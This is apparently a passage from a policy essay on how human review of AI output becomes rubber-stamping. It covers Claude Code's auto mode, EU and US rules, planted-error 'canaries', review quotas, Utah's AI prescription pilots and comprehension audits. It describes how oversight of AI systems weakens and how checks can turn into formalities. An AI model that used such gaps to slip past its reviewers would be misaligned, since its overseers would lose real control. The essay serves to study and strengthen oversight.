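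Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who uses auto mode for all of his own coding, often running three or four sessions at once. When Claude Code reviews other people's changes on his behalf, he turns auto mode off and looks at each review himself. His employer and his capacity for attention are the same in both cases, but different people would suffer from a mistake. This is a single case that Anthropic chose to publish, but it is a good example of someone deciding where to check.

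Anthropic also reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. They chose to adopt it, so they may have been more productive already. If auto mode caused the increase, it moved some of the work from the person clicking "allow" to the colleague who reads the finished code. If that colleague's review hours stay the same, they have about a fifth less time for each pull request.

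Anthropic could help show whether employers affect approval rates by publishing the rates separately for individual subscribers and people on company accounts. If hobbyists also approve 97% of requests, employers' deadlines can't be the main reason for that rate. A lower rate among hobbyists would be harder to interpret, because they may ask the agent to do different things.

### When an organisation changes the pace

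A company that changes its review target creates a natural experiment if someone measures errors before and after. The pharmacy chain Walgreens dropped measures of speed from its pharmacists' performance reviews in 2022, after some people alleged that the practice could lead to dangerous mistakes. Cigna said in 2024 that it was reassessing its spreadsheet. Neither company seems to have published what happened to errors afterwards. Anthropic loosened human review in August 2026, but its published comparison covers how many dangerous commands each method caught in a test, not how many defects later reached users.

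A comparison over time can mislead if other things change too. Suppose the insurance company halves the quota at its northern office to 100 letters a day and leaves its southern office at 200. Over the next three months, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch rises from 30% to 50% in the north and from 30% to 36% in the south. The south's improvement must have another cause, perhaps a better display or a widely publicised mistake. The best estimate of the quota's effect is therefore the north's rise of 20 percentage points minus the south's 6, which is 14. Even this estimate would be wrong if the company had chosen the northern office because its reviewers were already improving.

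Cigna may already have data for a similar test. If it assigned cases to whichever doctor was free, fast and slow doctors received similar cases on average. Independent doctors could then re-examine a random sample of each group's decisions and count the wrong denials. Successful appeals alone would not be enough, because so few patients appeal. The comparison would show whether fast doctors make more mistakes. But fast doctors may also differ in skill, so a change in the minutes allotted would give better evidence of the target's effect.

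Researchers could also study court filings. Some courts have begun to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* describes. If courts adopt such rules at different times, researchers could draw random filings from before and after each change and use software to look up every citation. They could then measure how common invented cases are among filings that nobody challenged, without relying on judges to notice the fakes. They could also compare lawyers in large firms, lawyers working alone and people representing themselves, who face the same rule but have very different employers, or none.

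## Which rules and working arrangements could make review real?

When a court requires lawyers to confirm that every cited case exists, it specifies what they must check. Most laws on AI are vaguer. They require a person to take part in a decision, or to be able to intervene, but let the employer decide how many items that person handles.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing. It puts the main duty on the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera, two competent people must separately confirm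 a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities can be exempt if this requirement is disproportionate under national or EU law.

Knowing that an AI makes mistakes is, by itself, weak protection against following its bad advice. The students in Skitka's NASA experiment knew that their aid made mistakes and still followed most of its wrong advice. Workload, which the employer controls, also matters. Article 26, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires employers to choose overseers with competence, training and authority and to give them "the necessary support", but leaves employers free to organise their own resources. A court may have to decide whether that support includes enough time for review.

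These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the duties were due to start, and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. According to the law firm VdA, the date for AI built into regulated products is now 2 August 2028.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. A company can avoid the restriction by involving a person, but only if the involvement is meaningful. The EU's data-protection authorities say in their guidance that a "token gesture" does not count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the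 German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

The GDPR test addresses rubber-stamping better than Article 14 of the AI Act does, because it depends on what the reviewer actually did. But it is hard to enforce, since a rejected applicant rarely knows whether anyone opened the file.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, applies a similar test to health insurance. Only a licensed doctor or another competent clinician may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, and that clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. Cigna's doctors already signed its denials, so a rule requiring only a signature would have changed nothing. The duty to consider the patient's history is easier to enforce, because a log of 1.2-second signatures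 would be proof that nobody had read it. But the Act sets no minimum time, and it would be much harder to challenge a doctor who kept each file open for 30 seconds. State insurance law also mostly doesn't apply to employers who pay their staff's medical claims themselves.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, whose work Doctorow drew on, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). His argument runs roughly as follows:

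1. Governments allow risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies assume. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and do little better when the algorithm comes with an explanation.
3. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe, and agencies adopt systems they should have rejected.
4. When a system does harm, the blame falls on the overseer instead of the officials who bought it or the company that built it.

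The second premise is too strong as a general claim about people. In several experiments, people checked better when they were held accountable for accuracy, and Swedish radiologists working with AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms. Green needs only the weaker premise that nobody should assume oversight works in a particular setting until someone has measured it there. The third premise needs evidence about what agencies would have done without the policies, and some would surely have bought the software anyway.

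Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would also need evidence that they could do the job. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only if they approved. To address worries about wrong refusals, a benefits office would have to test caseworkers on refusals it knew to be wrong and publish how many they caught, instead of just promising that a caseworker will look at each refusal.

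Defenders of human oversight reply that it works under the right conditions. Sterz and colleagues, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, conclude that a morally responsible overseer with fitting intentions is generally suited to reducing the risks of high-risk AI. They also require that the overseer have real power over the outcome and know enough about the case, which is compatible with most of what Green says. The two sides differ mainly over how often workplaces will meet these conditions and who should have to prove that they do.

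Another reply is that approval in advance cannot cover everything. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the ways an AI agent might fail before people start using it, so someone has to watch it at work. A person can also listen to an applicant whose circumstances no test covered. Green's remedy has a weakness too, because a committee can rubber-stamp a 300-page justification as easily as a caseworker can rubber-stamp a refusal. Still, a committee decides once, in public and with time to ask for evidence, so it has a better chance of reviewing properly than a caseworker with 200 files. The burden of proof Green proposes seems right, and an employer whose reviewers catch errors should have little trouble meeting it.

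### Deciding what the reviewer is for

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, describes a common mistake by policymakers. They notice that machines are bad at something people do well, such as handling unusual cases, and add a person in the hope of getting the strengths of both. The paper calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The combination has weaknesses that neither part has alone. For example, a person who handles unusual cases well may stop noticing them after a month of watching a machine handle routine ones.

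Crootof and her co-authors also point out that lawmakers want people in the loop for many reasons. An insurance reviewer might be there to correct errors, give the customer a hearing, explain the decision, slow things down, take responsibility, or just preserve a job. A reviewer who corrects errors needs the policy document and six minutes, while one who gives customers a hearing needs a telephone and may do the job well without ever finding a mistake in a letter. If the law only requires "human review", the employer can pick the cheapest role. They want regulators to choose the role and then regulate the whole system of person, machine and workplace.

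### A minimum time for each item

For decades, US federal regulations have limited technicians who read cervical smears to 100 slides a day, spread over at least eight hours. That allows an average of four minutes and 48 seconds a slide. The limit followed press reports that overworked technicians were misreading smears. Laboratories must also re-examine at least a tenth of the slides that technicians pass as normal.

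A cap like this gives reviewers more time for each review. It also stops rivals from undercutting a careful employer by rushing their own reviewers. With a limit of 80 letters a day for each reviewer, the insurance office would have to hire at least two more people to cover 200 letters.

Giving reviewers more time does less to make them pay attention or want to find errors. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, unlimited time did not make people reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers, and the forced wait in Buçinca's experiment helped only partly.

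A minimum review time for each item is easy to evade, because a reviewer can open a letter and do something else until the time is up. A daily cap is harder to evade, because a reviewer limited to 80 letters can't take on more by hurrying. But employers can press regulators to change what counts as an item. When machines began to pick out the parts of a slide most worth viewing, American regulators let a slide count as half a slide if the technician looked only at those parts. That may have been sensible, but it doubled the number of slides a technician could review in a day.

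Mitchell and colleagues suggest using review time as a warning sign. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the work becomes more complex, the reviewer may have stopped checking. They warn that tracking review time is also workplace surveillance, and that a manager could later use the data to judge performance.

### Planting errors

Airport scanners can insert the image of an imaginary gun into the X-ray of a real bag and immediately show the screener whether they caught it. An insurance office could do something similar by adding ten faulty letters a day to the real 200. After six days, it would have 60 results for each reviewer who saw them all, and it could learn far more from these than from the approval rate. If a reviewer caught 30, for example, their true catch rate would probably be between 37% and 63%.

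The pattern of misses would also help identify their cause, more easily than the other arrangements could. A reviewer who catches nearly everything at 10 a.m. but little at 4 p.m. is probably tired. One whose misses cluster before a deadline needs more time, and one who catches every wrong name but no misapplied exclusions needs to learn some insurance law.

Planting errors might improve checking as well as measure it. People miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common, and planting makes them more common. It also gives people feedback, which they seldom get from real mistakes. The evidence for this comes mostly from laboratory work on visual search. Anthropic planted commands, and Evans and colleagues added cancers to a hospital's workload, but both measured how much people missed, not whether months of planting made them better at checking.

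Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and propose that a reviewer who misses one should get a break, a change of task or retraining. A reprimand would give reviewers a reason to study how the planted letters differ from real ones. Managers tend to plant errors that are easy to invent. If an office plants only misspelt surnames, its reviewers could score 95% and still approve every misapplied exclusion. Someone must also remove every planted letter before it reaches a customer.

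### Rotation and practice

Breaks and changes of task address lapses in attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between AI-assisted and unaided versions of the same work, which also maintains the skill they need to judge the AI's output. The insurance reviewer might draft letters without AI every Friday.

The evidence for short periods away from the machine is fairly good, but it comes from simulators. Half-hour breaks restored vigilance in Mackworth's experiments, and Parasuraman's volunteers monitored automation better after briefly doing the task themselves. The colonoscopy studies are the closest test of whether such periods preserve skill, but their results conflict on whether doctors who use AI lose any skill.

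Rotating reviewers does little good if it only moves them from one approval task to another. Someone who checks refusal letters in the morning and complaint replies in the afternoon is still checking machine output that is nearly always right. Breaks also do little good if the quota stays the same, because reviewers have to make up the time.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Employers can also check all of an AI's output at first, and less of it as the AI proves reliable. Utah is testing this with an AI that prescribes acne treatment. The state can suspend some of its rules for companies testing AI products, and on 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI chooses from a set of approved creams and gels. It cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

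A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For about the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, doctors check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly sample. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, says doctors review 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or is passed to a doctor by the system. ABC also reports that two doctors, not one, independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients.

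This is a reasonable way to spend doctors' time if the early checks are sound and the later sample is large enough to notice trouble. Suppose the AI issues 250 prescriptions a week and a doctor reviews 25 of them, chosen at random. The first two stages last at least 12 weeks, so sampling could run for at most 40 weeks of the pilot year. The table assumes that the doctor recognises every error in the sample:

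| Prescriptions reviewed | Error rate needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error | Chance of finding an error if 1 in 100 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (one week's sample) | 11.3% | 22% |
| 100 (the first stage, or four weeks of samples) | 3.0% | 63% |
| 500 (everyone in the second stage) | 0.6% | 99% |
| 1,000 (40 weeks of samples) | 0.3% | almost 100% |

One week's sample would reliably reveal a problem only if more than one prescription in nine were wrong. If the doctor recognises only half of the errors, every figure in the middle column doubles. The number of prescriptions sampled matters much more here than the percentage. If the company had only 40 patients a week, a 10% sample would be four prescriptions.

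Sampling is even worse for detecting a change in the error rate. Suppose 1% of prescriptions are wrong and a software update raises this to 2%. If the company raised the alarm whenever four weeks of samples contained two or more errors, it would raise a false alarm about a quarter of the time before the update and miss the problem 40% of the time after it.

Rare and serious errors are the hardest to catch by sampling. Doctors generally advise against retinoid creams during pregnancy. If one prescription in 1,000 were for a retinoid cream for a pregnant patient, there would be about ten such errors in 40 weeks, and the samples would have a 63% chance of including at least one. A fixed software rule that blocks these prescriptions would protect patients better. Reviewing every reported side effect also helps because it directs doctors to the cases most likely to contain an error, although some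 patients will stop using the cream without telling anyone.

The rule for moving to the next stage is weaker than the sampling. According to ABC News, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state. In the first stage, 95% agreement means at most five disagreements in 100. If doctors would disagree with the system 8% of the time in the long run, it would still have about an 18% chance of meeting the 95% threshold.

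More importantly, the agreement rate measures how often doctors approve the AI's prescriptions, not how carefully they check them. A doctor who approved all 100 without reading them would report perfect agreement, and the AI could then prescribe without prior approval. Careless checking therefore leads the state to relax its checks sooner. Using two independent doctors helps only if each chooses a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. Utah could also test the reviewers by planting unsuitable prescriptions among the first 100.

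It also matters who the doctors work for. Mitchell and colleagues say that a reviewer should not benefit from the output they approve. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, is one of the doctors overseeing the pilot. He told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand and that the pilot was "just a chance to do it live". He may well be right, but a reviewer who starts with that belief has less reason to look for errors. The company sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes.

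Utah has had this difficulty before, in a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The pilot's results for the first five months came from reviews by Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has since begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board had signed a letter of concern about the pilot, according to the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026).

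The earlier pilot is stricter in one respect, because doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If they found no errors, they could be 95% confident that the error rate for that class was below 1.2%. Nolla's first 100 patients may be spread over several treatments. If there were five treatments with 20 patients each, finding no errors would only show, with the same confidence, that the error rate for each treatment was below 14%.

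In 1943 the engineer Harold Dodge published a factory inspection plan that solved part of this problem. Inspectors examine every item until they have seen a set number in a row without a defect, then examine only a sample, and return to examining every item as soon as they find a defect in the sample. The stages Nolla has announced only ever reduce review. A rule that restored full review after a serious error or a major software update would make sampling more useful, because finding an error could then change how much is reviewed.

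For acne creams, even a weak sample may be enough, since most mistakes do little harm and patients check in every week. The same plan would be reckless for drugs with dangerous side effects. Utah's approval may also not be enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system counts as a medical device that needs federal permission.

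### Comprehension audits

A reviewer can have plenty of time and still not understand the work. In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed a test of understanding for companies that use AI to develop AI. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and calls in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they must explain, without help from AI, what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. Together they must answer questions on every important aspect of the work. They don't have to explain the inner workings of the model, which nobody fully understands.

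If the team fails an audit, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything. The company may not discipline anyone or mark them down for failing, a rule meant to keep the audits from turning engineers into scapegoats.

The audits mainly address the ability to judge, but they also give a team a motive to read the code, because it expects to be questioned. As evidence of the problem, Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a programming library understood the library less well. No company has yet tried the audits, and the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose would not require the company to stop anything.

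A fairly small number of random audits can catch a widespread loss of understanding. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only one project in 20 would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. But a few audits give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. One failure in 17 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to nearly 29%.

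An engineer can understand a system's design and still approve a change to it unread, so passing an audit does not show that engineers read changes before approving them. Audits could also become a formality, because teams could learn the usual questions and an auditor who depends on the company for fees or access might ask easy ones. To prevent this, Bodkin and colleagues propose announcing audits at short notice, rotating the auditors and having a board oversee them. They admit that competition between AI companies could still weaken the standard unless governments made it compulsory.

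### Making the deployer pay

Liability gives the organisation a motive to arrange proper checks and lets it decide how. In the earlier insurance example, a $3 check was not worthwhile for the firm, which lost $400 on each wrong letter while the customer lost $1,600. The check would be worthwhile if the firm had to compensate every customer for that loss.

But many customers never discover the mistake. If a share *q* of affected customers claim compensation successfully, an error costs the firm 400 + 1,600*q* dollars on average, and checking pays only if *q* is above one in eight. American customers appealed 0.2% of denials in 2021. If *q* were anywhere near that low, liability would not change the firm's behaviour unless courts added penalties well above the customer's loss or a regulator looked for wrong refusals itself.

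The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its service and bars it from using its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. TechTarget reports that the health-law scholar Michelle Mello had found the contract for the Doctronic pilot unclear about who is responsible for injuries. According to IT Brief UK, Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that explicitly covers its AI.

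Insurance can weaken or strengthen the motive that liability gives a company to make review real. A flat premium makes each error nearly free to the company, whereas an insurer that inspects the review process and charges more for a bad one would do some of the regulator's work. Liability also leaves a gap for small losses, because few people will sue over something like the wrong acne cream. A company can also pass its liability on by blaming the doctor who signed, as in Elish's moral crumple zone, so the rule has to stop it from recovering the cost from a reviewer who never had time to check.

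### A say over the pace

Doctorow's remedy for the warehouse was a trade union. Reviewers could negotiate a limit on the number of items they check, or each could have the right to stop the work. Toyota gave its assembly workers a cord to pull when they see a fault, which summons help and can halt the line. An insurance reviewer with a similar right could hold back a batch of flood letters after finding two errors in it, without asking a manager who has a target to meet.

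This deals with time and uses knowledge that managers often lack. Debby Day, for example, knew which of Cigna's cases took longer than the minutes allotted. A 2021 California law partly does this for warehouses. Employers must tell workers their quotas and may not enforce a quota that prevents them from taking breaks or following safety rules. The law is meant to prevent injuries, but lawmakers could write a similar rule for reviewers that voids any quota that leaves too little time for a proper check.

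The argument for letting reviewers set their own pace rests more on arithmetic and testimony like Day's than on measured errors. Lawyers who work alone set their own pace, yet hundreds of them filed documents citing invented cases. Control over the pace makes checking possible, but reviewers still need a reason to check.

A right to slow down is of little use if reviewers lose their bonuses for using it, and a union can trade it away. Reviewers might accept more money per letter instead of fewer letters, and the customers who would benefit from slower review take no part in that negotiation.
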